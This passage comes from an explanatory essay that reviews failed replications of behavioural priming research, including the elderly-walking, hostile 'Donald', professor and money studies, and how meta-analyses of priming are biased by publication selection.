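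He is probably right about those cases, but some of the disagreement is over more ordinary questions, such as whether a direct task had enough trials or whether response times identify a prime better than guesses do. The answers do not depend on a theory of consciousness.

### Unconscious influences on decisions

The effects described so far are changes in how fast people press a key. Newell and Shanks examined the much larger claim that unconscious influences shape people's decisions, and concluded in 2014 that there was little convincing evidence for it. They required a test of awareness to be reliable, ask about the information that drove the choice, come as soon as possible after the choice, and give people the same cues they had when they made it. Many well-known studies fail at least one of these requirements.

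In a 2007 study, Hassin and colleagues flashed the Israeli flag or a scrambled version of it for 16 milliseconds before each of several political questions. The flag changed people's answers and apparently even how they voted in a later general election. In a direct test, participants could not tell the flag from the scrambled version. Newell and Shanks reply that people who are unsure may answer "scrambled" even when they caught sight of the flag, and that such tests are so hard that people stop trying. In experiments by Pratte and Rouder, people became better at identifying nearly invisible stimuli when the researchers mixed in some easy ones to keep participants motivated.

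Newell and Shanks also looked at decisions that involve no hidden stimulus. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from several decks, some of which lose money in the long run. An influential theory held that people start to sweat slightly before choosing a bad deck, and that this bodily signal steers them away before they know why. But in most of the evidence Newell and Shanks reviewed, people could say which decks were good by about the 20th card, chose them more often by about the 40th, and began to sweat more before bad choices only by about the 80th. In one study the sweating did come before the better choices, but participants were aware of the good decks at least as early as they preferred them.

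Dijksterhuis, Evans, Hassin and their co-authors rejected Newell and Shanks's starting assumption that decisions are conscious until someone proves otherwise, arguing that every conscious thought must have unconscious causes. Some of these critics suspected Newell and Shanks of treating consciousness as a separate substance that acts on the brain. Newell and Shanks deny this, saying that all mental states are brain states and that a conscious belief can still cause an action, just as a line of software can make a printer start. This is a good answer to the charge of dualism, but the dispute over the burden of proof is harder to resolve, because the conclusion depends on it when the evidence is weak.

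Other critics argued that people's explanations, even accurate ones, may come after the decision and play no part in it. Shanks and Newell accept that this is hard to rule out, and suggest testing whether people's reports predict their choices better than bodily reactions do. They also concede that some category-learning experiments give impressive evidence of unconscious influence, although those experiments asked about awareness only afterwards.

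The critics' strongest evidence came from careful experiments with masked primes, described by Finkbeiner and Coltheart and separately by Snodgrass and colleagues. Shanks and Newell agreed that these experiments "appear convincingly to demonstrate subliminal effects", but how far the effects reach is still disputed. Shanks and Newell say that almost all recent decision research with subliminal primes falls short of the standards in that work, and they want to see whether the effects last longer than a few tens of milliseconds. Duration matters for the claim that a hidden flag can change a vote, because the flag's influence would have to last until polling day.

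## Do reminders change how people judge and act?

The best-known experiments on behavioural priming have failed to replicate. Psychologists reported that students walked more slowly after reading words about old age, did better in a quiz after thinking about professors, and worked longer on a puzzle after reading about money. When other teams repeated these experiments with more people, they found effects close to zero.

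### From a reminder to a judgment or an action

In theories of both semantic and behavioural priming, reading a word makes an idea more *accessible*, meaning that it comes to mind more easily for a while. Behavioural priming also requires the idea to change what the person concludes or does.

The accessible idea may affect a judgment. Someone who sends back a dirty fork in a restaurant could be aggressive or just particular, and an observer who already has hostility in mind may be more likely to settle on "aggressive". The prime has to do fairly little here, because the observer has to form some impression anyway and the behaviour fits both descriptions.

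A primed idea may also trigger matching behaviour with no judgment in between. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) argued that the mental representations people use to perceive a behaviour are closely connected to those they use to perform it, so activating one tends to activate the other. Psychologists call this the *perception–behaviour link*. Bargh and colleagues traced the idea to William James, who held in 1890 that merely thinking about an action makes it more likely. They also cited a 1983 experiment by Carver and colleagues, in which people gave a supposed learner longer electric shocks after hostile words had appeared too briefly for them to notice. But the participants had been told to give shocks, so the words could only have changed how they gave them. Bargh and colleagues wanted to show that a prime could produce behaviour nobody had asked for.

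In their first experiment, 34 students unscrambled sentences that contained rude, polite or neutral words. Each student then went to find the experimenter, who was talking to someone else and ignored them for up to ten minutes. Students who had read rude words waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting, compared with 519 seconds after neutral words and 558 after polite ones. The averages don't show that 21 of the 34 students never interrupted.

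Rude words might have led students to interrupt the experimenter by making him seem rude. That would be an effect on judgment and would not require a direct link to behaviour. Bargh and colleagues therefore had the students rate his politeness on a scale from −3 to +3. The average ratings were 0.4 after rude words, 0.8 after neutral words and 0.6 after polite words. These did not differ significantly, and Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had acted directly on behaviour. This is weak support, because a modest difference in how students saw him could easily go undetected with 31 ratings split across three groups.

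Stereotype priming requires a longer chain of effects than semantic priming. Words such as "bingo" and "Florida" have to activate the idea of old people, that idea has to activate the idea of slowness, and that has to make the person walk more slowly. The activation must also last until the person has finished the word task and left the room, whereas in the semantic-priming experiments the target usually followed the prime within a second or two.

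### Hostile words and "Donald"

Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer published the classic experiment on judgment in 1979. Participants saw groups of four words and underlined three that made a sentence. For example, "hand break his nose" could become "break his nose" or "break his hand". For some participants 80% of the sentences described hostile acts, and for others 20% did. A second researcher, supposedly running a different study, then gave them a story about a man called Donald whose behaviour was ambiguous. Participants rated him from 0 to 10 on six traits, such as hostile, unfriendly and kind, and Srull and Wyer combined the ratings into one hostility score.

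People unscrambled 30 or 60 sentences, read one of two stories, and gave their ratings immediately, an hour later or a day later. With two levels of hostility in the sentences, this made 24 combinations, with only four of the 96 participants in each. Among those who rated Donald immediately after 30 sentences, the group given mostly hostile sentences gave an average of 8.57 and the other group 5.56, with eight people in each group. Srull and Wyer also reported that the influence of the words was sometimes detectable after 24 hours.

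A difference of three points on a scale of 0 to 10 is very large, and Wyer himself said in 2016 that the article's statistics might contain an error. In a similar study that he and Srull published in 1980, the standard deviations were about six times as large and the effect was much smaller. The original data no longer exist, so nobody can check for an error.

*Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) repeated the immediate test in 26 laboratories with 7,373 students. Wyer supplied materials and advised on the plan. The original sentences no longer existed, so the team wrote new ones and tested them beforehand. They also changed the man's name from Donald to Ronald, because after the 2016 American election the original name might have brought Donald Trump to mind.

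Their main analysis covered the 22 laboratories that ended up with at least 100 people in each group, 5,610 people in all. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. This difference is barely significant and about a fortieth of the original. It equals 0.06 standard deviations, and a researcher would need 4,362 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. People also rated five ambiguous acts, such as refusing to pay rent until the landlord paints the apartment. Contrary to the prediction, the hostile-sentence group rated these 0.08 points lower, but the difference was not significant.

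Wyer had warned during the planning of the 2018 replication that the setting might matter. In 1979 people came to a laboratory in groups of four to eight, and the sentences seemed unrelated to the study they had signed up for. In 2018 they sat in lecture halls and worked through a long booklet of tasks, which may have made them hurry. But Srull and Wyer themselves used a two-hour packet of supposedly unrelated tasks in 1980 and reported that the priming worked.

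McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues designed a second project, *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021), to meet such objections. They tested people in quiet laboratories at nearly all of the sites, and the comparison group now saw no hostile sentences, to make the contrast as large as possible. Twenty-eight teams ran a close replication with the 2018 materials, and 29 ran a conceptual replication with phrases and stories they had written and tested on their own students. The new stories addressed the worry that a story from the 1970s might mean something different to students today or in another country. The two analysts worked separately, without knowing which group had read the hostile words.

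People who read hostile words gave slightly more hostile ratings, by 0.09 standard deviations in the close replications and 0.06 in the conceptual ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence intervals reached up to 0.22 and 0.15, so a small effect is still possible, but both limits were clearly below 0.35, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect a typical laboratory could detect. They also checked the data for two effects that should appear in any sound sample, and found both. Men reported being about 8 centimetres taller than women, and people who called reading a hobby reported reading more books. These results rule out garbled data and wholly careless answers, but nobody measured whether the sentences brought hostility to mind more easily.

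One flaw in the project was that it excluded more people from one group than the other. The researchers dropped people who skipped items, failed an attention check or guessed that the sentences were meant to affect their ratings, which removed 38% of the hostile-word group in the close replications but only 30% of the comparison group. Uneven exclusions can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the people who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike. However, the effect was still only 0.07 with everyone included, so the exclusions probably did not hide a larger effect.

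### Old-age words and walking speed

The walking experiment is the best-known test of the perception–behaviour link. Bargh and colleagues gave 30 students a scrambled-sentence test, supposedly to measure their language skills. For half of them, the sentences contained words that Americans associate with old people, such as "grey", "wrinkle", "bingo" and "Florida". The researchers left out every reference to slowness, so any effect on walking would have to come through the stereotype. As each student left, someone pretending to wait for a professor secretly timed their walk along 9.75 metres of corridor with a stopwatch.

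Students who had read words related to old age took 8.28 seconds to walk down a corridor, and the others took 7.30. A repeat with 30 new students gave 8.20 and 7.23. *Elderly Priming*, an August 2026 Replication Index article on the history of the finding, gives the effect sizes as d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. These are very large effects for a few words in a language test. With 15 people per group, a difference is significant only if d is at least 0.75, so the experiment could not have reported a smaller effect as a success.

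Bargh and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that words like "lonely" and "bitter" had slowed people's walking by making them sad. Another 33 students did the sentence test and then rated their mood. Those who had read the old-age words rated themselves slightly happier and more energetic, but the difference was not significant.

#### The Brussels experiments

*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the walking experiment with 120 students at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The researchers asked 80 people which adjectives they associated with old age, so that the words in the French sentences would suit Belgians. Students given the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39. The first group was thus slightly faster, the opposite of the original finding, but the difference was not statistically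 significant. With 60 people per group, an experiment has about a 99% chance of detecting an effect of 0.79 standard deviations, but only about a 60% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The result is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the one first reported, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

Doyen and colleagues suspected that experimenters who knew what to expect had influenced the students in the original study. They wrote, incorrectly, that the 1996 article described no precaution to keep the person who handed out the sentences from knowing which version each student had. The article says that the experimenter packed the tests in advance and picked a packet at random. This precaution may not have been enough, because in Brussels it was very easy to tell a student's group from a glance at the sheet.

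In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues told five experimenters that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and told another five that the words would make people walk faster. After an hour of briefing, each experimenter tested a first participant who was secretly working with the researchers and walked at the predicted speed. Each then tested five real students, knowing which of them had read the old-age words. The sensors ran as before, but the researchers told the experimenters that the sensors were unreliable and asked them to use a stopwatch as well.

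When experimenters expected the old-age words to slow students down, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for students who had read those words and 6.52 for the others, a significant difference. When experimenters expected the words to speed students up, the sensors recorded 6.07 and 6.01 seconds, almost no difference. But these experimenters' stopwatch times were 5.80 seconds for the old-age words and 6.43 for the neutral ones, so the speed-up appeared only in their own timing.

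Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words can affect walking, but only when the experimenter's behaviour points the same way. They reasoned that expectations alone could not explain the results, because students did not speed up when the experimenter expected them to. This seems to overstate the evidence for the words. Even students who had read neutral words walked more slowly with experimenters who expected slowness (6.52 seconds against 6.01), which suggests either that these experimenters slowed everyone down or that their students happened to be slower. Each combination had only about a dozen students. Walking times also varied much less than in the first experiment, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds instead of 1.1 to 2.2, and nothing in the design explains why. The experiment is good evidence that experimenters' expectations can bias stopwatch timings, but weak evidence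 that the words affect walking.

It may not explain the 1996 result either. Bargh replied that neither the experimenter nor the person with the stopwatch knew which group each student was in. Without that knowledge, a person could still time students inaccurately but could not easily favour one group.

#### Bargh's objections and the earlier attempts

Bargh's reply, which Replication Index recounts, also listed differences that might explain the failure. He said the Brussels team had told students to walk straight down the hall, which made them think about their walking. Their article mentions only that they clearly directed students to the end of the corridor, and the 1996 students had also been told where to go. He suggested that Belgians might not link old age with slowness, which is possible, but he had never checked whether his own students did. His most interesting objection was that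 putting old-age words in all 30 sentences made the theme too obvious.

There were failures before the one in Brussels. In 1998 Dijksterhuis and colleagues ran two experiments that included Bargh's comparison and found non-significant effects of 0.25 and 0.29. They were studying whether people walk faster after thinking about one particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, and presented the weak result as a side issue. In 2002 Hull and colleagues found an effect only in self-conscious people, and in 2006 Cesario and colleagues found a non-significant 0.23. A 2011 study by Natalie Wyer, however, found a large effect of 0.70 on walking speed. The record before 2012 was therefore mixed, but readers would have had trouble seeing this because the published articles presented the weak results as discoveries about when priming works.

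In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had endorsed this research in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, wrote to Bargh and other priming researchers to warn of "a train wreck". He proposed that they work together to replicate the effects. A study of 400 people would have had about a 98% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The collaboration never took place. Bargh later told a journalist that he did not want to give graduate students such stigmatised work, and that nobody would believe him anyway.

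### Professors and quiz scores

In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people scored 13% better on a trivia test after thinking about professors than after thinking about soccer hooligans. Thinking about professors can't give people facts they don't know, so if the effect is real, it presumably works through effort, confidence or a more careful choice among the answers.

O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) organised a registered replication with 40 laboratories and 6,454 people. Before it began, the original researchers, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg, ran the experiment twice more with a colleague to settle the procedure. According to O'Donnell and colleagues, these two unpublished runs found a difference of only 2% to 3%, and a gender difference, with men showing the effect. The overall difference was about four-fifths smaller than in the original study.

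The main analysis covered 4,493 people in 23 laboratories, who answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Those who had thought about professors scored 0.14 percentage points higher, about a twenty-fourth of one question. The original difference would have been nearly four questions on this test. The reminder's effect did not differ between men and women.

Dijksterhuis has accepted this result, conceding in Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* (2019) that the professor study "did not pass the test of time". He says he has no doubt that behavioural priming works in real life, and argues that the old experiments did not study it properly. He may be right, but without those experiments there is much less reason to believe that it works.

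### Money and flags

In 2006 Vohs, Mead and Goode reported that subtle reminders of money made people more self-reliant. Students who had received one worked longer on a difficult puzzle before asking for help. A team led by Doug Rohrer repeated this with 180 students. One group unscrambled sentences with money words, another sat next to a pile of play money, and a third had no reminder. The students could ask for a hint with a spatial puzzle when they got stuck. Scientific American reports that the students who had reminders behaved no differently from those who had none.

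Eugene Caruso and colleagues reported in 2013 that reminding people of money made them more likely to endorse free-market capitalism. The first *Many Labs* project, which Klein and colleagues published in 2014, tested this kind of reminder. It also tested a 2011 study that had reported that seeing an American flag moved people toward Republican positions. That study resembled the Israeli flag experiment described earlier, except that people could see the flag.

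In the Many Labs replication project, dozens of laboratories ran the same set of short experiments, which their participants completed on a computer in random order. Earlier replication projects had usually tested one finding in one laboratory. The new design gave each experiment thousands of participants and let the researchers compare results between places and between a university laboratory and the internet.

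The people who saw the money and flag reminders also showed strong anchoring effects in the same sessions. They were paying enough attention for a number on the screen to shift their estimates, but the reminders had no detectable effect on their opinions. This makes it harder to blame the null results on bored participants or a bad computer program. McCarthy and colleagues later counted the flag result among the failures that a lack of statistical power cannot explain.

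Caruso did not dispute the outcome for money priming. After running bigger and more systematic tests himself, he told the magazine that "there does not seem to be robust support" for the effects. As with the professor study, a researcher who had reported the finding gave it up after seeing larger samples, which is more persuasive than the same conclusion from lifelong sceptics.

### Did people notice the influence?

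The claim that behavioural primes work unconsciously usually depends on participants not noticing the influence. Researchers check this with a *funnel debriefing*, a series of questions that moves from broad to specific. The experimenter might first ask "What do you think this study was about?", then whether any of the tasks seemed related, and finally whether the words had affected the person's behaviour. Broad questions come first because a specific one can suggest the idea it asks about.

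Bargh and colleagues asked the walkers informally whether the sentences had influenced them, and nobody thought so. For a stricter test, they gave the sentences to 19 new students and ran a funnel debriefing immediately afterwards. Only one student noticed a connection with old age, and that student could not guess how it might affect behaviour. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the walking effect "occurred nonconsciously".

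Among the students who were given sentences with the old-age theme, the proportion who noticed it was probably nearer one in ten than one in 19, because the researchers had randomly given neutral sentences to some of the 19. None of the 19 had walked down the corridor either, so they could say whether they had spotted the theme but not whether it had affected how they walked.

Following Nisbett and Wilson, Doyen and colleagues note that people may be unaware of a stimulus, of their own response, or of the stimulus's influence on that response. They tested each kind of awareness separately. For the stimulus, they showed people four pictures (an athletic person, an Arab person, a disabled person and an old person) and asked which group the sentences had been about. For the response, they asked people to move a slider to show whether they had walked faster or slower than usual. Then they asked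 whether people saw a link between the sentences and their walking.

In the first Brussels experiment, only four of the 60 students given old-age words mentioned old people unprompted. But when asked to choose a picture, this group picked the old person more often than chance, while the other students spread their choices evenly. Many had apparently picked up the theme without mentioning it, so participants' reports are as unreliable here as they are with masked primes.

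Students who slowed down in the second experiment tended to put the slider on the slow side, so they had some awareness of their response. Yet about 95% of students in both experiments said that they saw no link between the sentences and their walking. This is equally consistent with an unnoticed influence and with no influence at all. In the first experiment the words had no measurable effect, so the 96% who saw no link were right. A debriefing can show that people were unaware of an influence only if there is separate evidence that the influence existed.

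Bargh and colleagues also reported an experiment with primes that people were not supposed to see. Before each trial of a dull counting task, the computer flashed a photograph of a young Black or white man's face for 13 to 26 milliseconds, followed by masks. After the task, it falsely reported that the data had been lost. Students shown Black faces reacted with more hostility than those shown white faces (2.79 against 2.13 on the researchers' ratings). There were 41 students, none African American, and two said they had seen faces. The evidence that the faces were invisible is thin by the standards in the previous section, because the researchers relied on pretesting and people's reports and ran no forced-choice test alongside the experiment.

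#### Do people who notice a prime correct for it?

Bargh and colleagues held that the direction of the effect depends on whether people realise that a prime may be influencing them. If they do not, their judgments move toward the prime, but if they do, they correct for it, often so much that their judgments move away from it. Molden's review describes the same pattern. People who suspect that the sentences have made them harsh would plausibly give Donald the benefit of the doubt.

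This makes the theory hard to test, because it can attribute priming to people being unaware of the reminder and a missing or reversed effect to their having noticed it. Bargh's objection to the 30 old-age sentences used in Brussels relies on this reasoning. The picture test gives his objection some support, since the Brussels students did pick up the theme. But nobody knows whether the 1996 students would have done equally well with the same four pictures, because they weren't given a picture test.

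Researchers can test the claim fairly if they measure awareness before they know the result, as the 2021 project on hostile words did. McCarthy and colleagues excluded people who guessed the purpose of the study, and the effect did not appear among the rest. They also asked everyone to rate, from 1 to 7, how much the sentences had influenced their judgment. If people correct for an influence they notice, priming should be strongest among those who felt none. The results leaned slightly that way in both the close and the conceptual replications, but neither trend was significant. Correction could still happen in other experiments, but it does not explain why this one found so little.

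### Seventy close replications

Four famous findings might not be representative, so Mac Giolla and colleagues collected every close replication of a behavioural-priming experiment that they could find. They counted a study only if the replicators named the experiment they were repeating and the original researchers claimed an effect on thoughts, attitudes or behaviour, not just on how fast people recognise words. This left 70 replications of 49 findings, with 30,372 participants in total, compared with 3,087 in the original studies.

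The average original effect was 0.72 standard deviations and the average replication effect was 0.14. The replication effect was smaller in 66 of the 70 comparisons. Only 12 replications, or 17%, produced a significant result in the original direction. Larger replications succeeded less often. The 12 successes had a median of 60 participants, and the 58 others had a median of 132. If the effects were real and small samples were missing them, larger replications should have succeeded more often.

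The results of the replications depended most on who ran them. Of the 18 replications whose team included at least one author of the original study, 12 succeeded, and the average effect was 0.40 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.58). None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded. Their average effect was 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03), and their results varied no more than chance alone would produce.

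| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

If all 52 effects were zero, about one replication would still be significant in the original direction by chance, and there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that none would be. The observed result would therefore be unremarkable in that case. If each independent team had even a 10% chance of success, all 52 would fail only about once in 240 times.

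Preregistered replications also failed more often, with 1 of 27 succeeding compared with 11 of the 43 others. This pattern is less reliable, since it was no longer significant when Mac Giolla and colleagues accounted for some findings having several replications. The original researchers may have succeeded because of special skill, the right conditions or more flexible analysis, but in any case others cannot build on an effect that appears only when its discoverers are involved.

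The count of zero successes depends partly on the counting rule. The 2018 project on hostile words found a difference in the original direction whose confidence interval just excluded zero, so a slightly different rule could have counted it as a success. The difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, though, and would hardly have changed the average. A more serious limit is that the independent teams tested only 35 findings and chose these themselves, perhaps because they already doubted them. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that other behavioural-priming effects may hold up better, but argue that supporters of those effects now have to show this with an independent replication.

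## Why do meta-analyses find priming where replications do not?

Meta-analyses of behavioural priming find average effects between 0.3 and 0.45, while independent replications average almost exactly zero in Mac Giolla and colleagues' count. The meta-analyses probably find an effect because they include most of the successful experiments and few of the failures, though some researchers think the effect is real and the replications are flawed.

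### The pooled studies

In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues pooled 862 effects from 351 studies in which researchers randomly gave people an incidental prime or a neutral alternative, then measured their behavior, such as how long they persisted with a task or how much they donated. The average effect was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40). Dai and colleagues called the effect robust and concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon".

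Earlier meta-analyses gave similar figures. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found an average effect of 0.35 across 133 studies that used words linked to an action or a goal. Dai and colleagues also list average effects of 0.40 for religious reminders, 0.31 for money, 0.44 for achievement, and 0.35 for trait words on impressions of other people. The last figure covers experiments like the one on hostile words and "Donald", where the 2018 multi-laboratory replication found an effect of 0.06.

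Bargh argued in 2012 that meta-analysis was the right way to settle whether priming replicates. A replication tests one procedure, often an old one. In *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*, Albarracin and Dai complain that critics picked a handful of well-known studies by unclear criteria and then declared the whole field irreproducible. A meta-analysis avoids this by including every study the analysts can find. That would be a strong argument if those studies were a fair sample of all the studies researchers ran.

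Even taken at face value, the average effect is weak evidence of unconscious influence. Participants could see the prime in 84% of the effects, and only 38% came from studies with a funnel debriefing. Dai and colleagues thought that participants in the other studies were unlikely to have guessed the purpose, because priming is subtle, but nobody measured this.

### How selection produces an average

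If 100 laboratories each compared two groups of 15 people, as Bargh did in the walking experiment, and the prime really shifted behaviour by 0.4 standard deviations, about 18 of them would find a significant effect. With groups this small, chance typically moves the measured effect up or down by about 0.37, and only measured effects of at least 0.75 are significant. If journals published only those 18 results, the published effects would average about 0.97, more than double the true effect.

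If the prime does nothing, two or three laboratories in 100 will still get a significant result in the predicted direction, and those results will average about 0.91. A reader who sees only significant results from studies of this size can therefore hardly tell a moderate effect from no effect. Pooling hundreds of them makes the average more precise but no less biased.

Real literatures are less extreme because they include some null results. With no true effect, a pool that contained every success and one in 28 of the other experiments would show an average effect of about 0.37. But the effects in the 2023 meta-analysis came from 545 separate samples, and researchers would have had to run about 9,000 experiments of this kind to produce a pool that size. That is hard to believe, so selection alone probably doesn't fully explain the meta-analysis's result.

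Flexible analysis makes false positives much easier to get. *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming* (Sherman and Rivers, 2021) describes a 2011 demonstration in which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used common research practices to "show" that hearing the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people report a later date of birth. A researcher who measures several outcomes and can analyse each in several ways may need only a few attempts to get a significant result. I think the meta-analytic average comes from selection and flexible analysis, perhaps with some real effects mixed in.

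### The studies Kahneman endorsed

*Reconstruction of a train wreck* (Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan, 2017) checked 31 studies from the priming chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in which Daniel Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option". It used the published statistics to estimate each study's power, and the median was 57%. About 18 of the 31 studies should therefore have produced a significant result, but all 31 did. If each had a 57% chance, this would happen about once in 37 million times. The true power was probably lower still, because selected results make such estimates too high. Schimmack and colleagues allow that some of the findings might hold up in larger studies.

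Kahneman, who called himself "a general believer", had already warned priming researchers in a 2012 letter that unpublished null results could undermine the field's reliance on meta-analysis. In a 2017 reply to Schimmack and colleagues, he accepted that he had placed too much faith in underpowered studies. The mistake was awkward because he and Amos Tversky had written in 1971 about researchers' exaggerated confidence in small samples.

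Sherman and Rivers think the letter did a lot of damage by questioning the field's integrity. In their view, it encouraged people to lump unreliable findings together with fraud such as that of Diederik Stapel, who invented data for some priming studies and eventually had more than 50 articles retracted. They are right that these are different problems. The arithmetic above assumes no dishonesty, only small studies and a preference for publishing the ones that worked.

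### Correcting for the missing studies

Dai and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias and tried to correct for it. Published effects averaged 0.39 and unpublished ones 0.26, and small studies tended to report larger effects than large ones.

One method, called PET–PEESE, uses this last pattern. The analyst plots each effect against the imprecision of its study, fits a line, and reads off the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. PET assumes a straight line and PEESE a curve. Selection models work differently. The analyst assumes that non-significant results were less likely to be included, and calculates what the average would be if they had been included fairly. The answer depends heavily on the method:

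| Analysis | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 |
| PEESE | 0.29 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| PET | 0.15 |
| Significant results 10,000 times as likely to be published | 0.14 |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction only | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

Most of these estimates differ significantly from zero, which is why Dai and colleagues call the effect robust to bias. The 0.03 estimate does not, but they consider it less appropriate because the data include negative effects, which suggests to them that journals published significant results in both directions. I don't find this very convincing, because negative effects could also be published when journals favor only predicted results, for example in a paper that reports several outcomes of which only one came out as predicted.

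Selection models also don't correct for every bias. They adjust for missing studies, but if a researcher turns a null result into a significant one by trying different analyses, the study is in the data with a wrong effect estimate.

#### The preregistered studies

The preregistered studies avoid much of this problem, but only three of the 224 reports in the meta-analysis mentioned preregistration. They contributed 13 effects with an average of 0.02 and a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.24. Dai and colleagues say that so few results are "not decisive, if informative at all". They are too few to rule out a small effect, but the interval excludes 0.37. A 2019 meta-analysis of money priming, which Dai and colleagues cite, found the same pattern, with an average of 0.31 overall and 0.01 in the preregistered studies.

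Dai and colleagues add that most of the preregistered studies were replications. They suggest that replicators can also make choices that favour the result they expect, and that journals may prefer a surprising failure to an unsurprising success. This is a fair worry in general, but it doesn't apply to the large registered replications of the hostile-word and professor experiments, because the journal had committed to publishing them before anyone collected the data.

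### What should the next study find?

The confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.40 describes the average effect, and the average would be a good guide to a new study only if all the effects were similar. They are not. Dai and colleagues' main model puts the variance of the true effects at about 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 0.4. A *prediction interval* takes this spread into account and gives the range in which the true effect of a new study should fall 95% of the time:

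0.37 ± 1.96 × 0.40, or about −0.42 to 1.15

So a new study drawn from the same mixture could have a very large effect, no effect, or a moderate effect in the wrong direction. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 18% of them are below zero.

Dai and colleagues did not report this interval, an omission Ulrich Schimmack emphasizes in *Priming*, an August 2026 critique from Replication Index. He argues that an effect is robust only if researchers can specify a procedure that produces it and then reproduce it, and that the meta-analysis identifies no such procedure. He also asks why the strongest defenders of priming are not running large preregistered experiments, which would settle the matter much faster than another analysis of old ones.

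A wide interval would be less of a problem if researchers knew what separated the strong effects from the weak ones. Dai and colleagues looked for such differences. Average effects were largest for primes about money (0.47), sex and romance (0.46) and stereotypes (0.44), but some of the best-known failed replications were of money and stereotype priming. Primes that people were not supposed to see had an average effect of 0.41 and visible ones 0.36, a difference that was not significant. If the effects were real, it would be odd for a word that people can barely see to work as well as one they read. Similar averages are what one would expect if the effects come mostly from selection, because the size of a selected effect depends mainly on the size of the sample.

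### Do the effects depend on unknown conditions?

The social psychologist Joseph Cesario argues in *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science* that nobody should expect a priming effect to appear in every context and population. He reasons that brains evolved to respond differently to different circumstances, so priming should be highly sensitive to the details of the experiment. Stroebe and Strack similarly argued in 2014 that the same materials may not bring the same idea to mind in other people at another time. A variable that changes the size of an effect is called a *moderator*.

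Albarracín and Dai give the example of a 2008 study in which Albarracín and colleagues reported that words such as "go" and "pause" changed how active people were in later tasks. The researchers had first used a lexical decision task to check that the words brought action or inaction to mind for students in Florida. A replication 13 years after that check used a different check, which failed to show that the words had activated the right ideas. If the words hadn't activated them, the replication didn't really test the theory.

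Daniel Simons, replying to Stroebe and Strack in 2014, argued that any competent researcher should be able to reproduce a reliable effect with the same procedure and enough participants. Otherwise a defender can explain away any failure, because studies always differ in some way. Gelman (2016), in *Priming Effects Replicate Just Fine, Thanks*, calls this the "moving-target approach" when discussing Bargh's defence of the walking experiment. Cesario himself accepts that we lack theories specifying where an effect should appear.

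There is also direct evidence against the idea that priming depends on hidden conditions. In the 2021 project on hostile words, 29 teams used materials they had tested on their own students, and together they still found no significant effect. If priming depended on hidden conditions, some independent replications should have met them by luck, and the results should have varied widely. But the 52 independent replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues counted varied no more than chance would produce.

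The moderator argument also fits badly with the meta-analysis. Defenders cite the pooled average as evidence that priming works across many methods and places, and Dai and colleagues found no significant difference between American studies and studies from other countries. An effect that general seems unlikely to disappear whenever an independent team repeats the original procedure.

### Were the participants paying attention?

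Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, reviewed 36 multi-laboratory projects and counted four successes and 27 complete failures. Priming did especially badly, with one success in 17 attempts when they included very short studies. They don't trust that success either. Participants expected people called "consumers" to save less water than people called "individuals", but "consume" is roughly the opposite of "conserve".

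Baumeister and colleagues suspect that the replications are biased toward failure. They argue that researchers who test their own theory have a strong reason to engage participants in the task. A researcher who contributes a small part to a large project will get a publication whatever happens, and has more reason to finish quickly. They found that replications often discarded 20–40% of their participants, and that many failed a *manipulation check*, which tests whether the procedure had its intended first effect, such as making people sad. None of the complete failures involved live social interaction, but most of the successes and partial successes did.

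They are right that an experiment that fails to make people sad can't show what sadness does. But they also report that none of the original studies had a failed manipulation check. The original researchers probably had some failed checks too and did not publish those studies, which is the selection problem again.

Inattention is also a poor explanation for the first Many Labs project's failure to replicate money and flag priming, since the same participants showed strong anchoring. Baumeister and colleagues reply that quick cognitive tasks need little engagement, whereas priming works by activating a motivation. But behavioural priming became famous because the words were supposed to act automatically, whatever the person was trying to do, and an effect that needs participants who care about the material would be more ordinary.

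The evidence on live interaction rests on very few successes, and it is at odds with the Brussels walking experiment. Students there met an experimenter in person, but the old-age words had no effect on a hidden measure of their walking speed.

### Does the design explain the difference?

Sherman and Rivers point out that the priming effects that replicate usually come from within-person experiments, while the disputed ones come from comparisons between groups. They think this difference matters more than whether the topic is "social".

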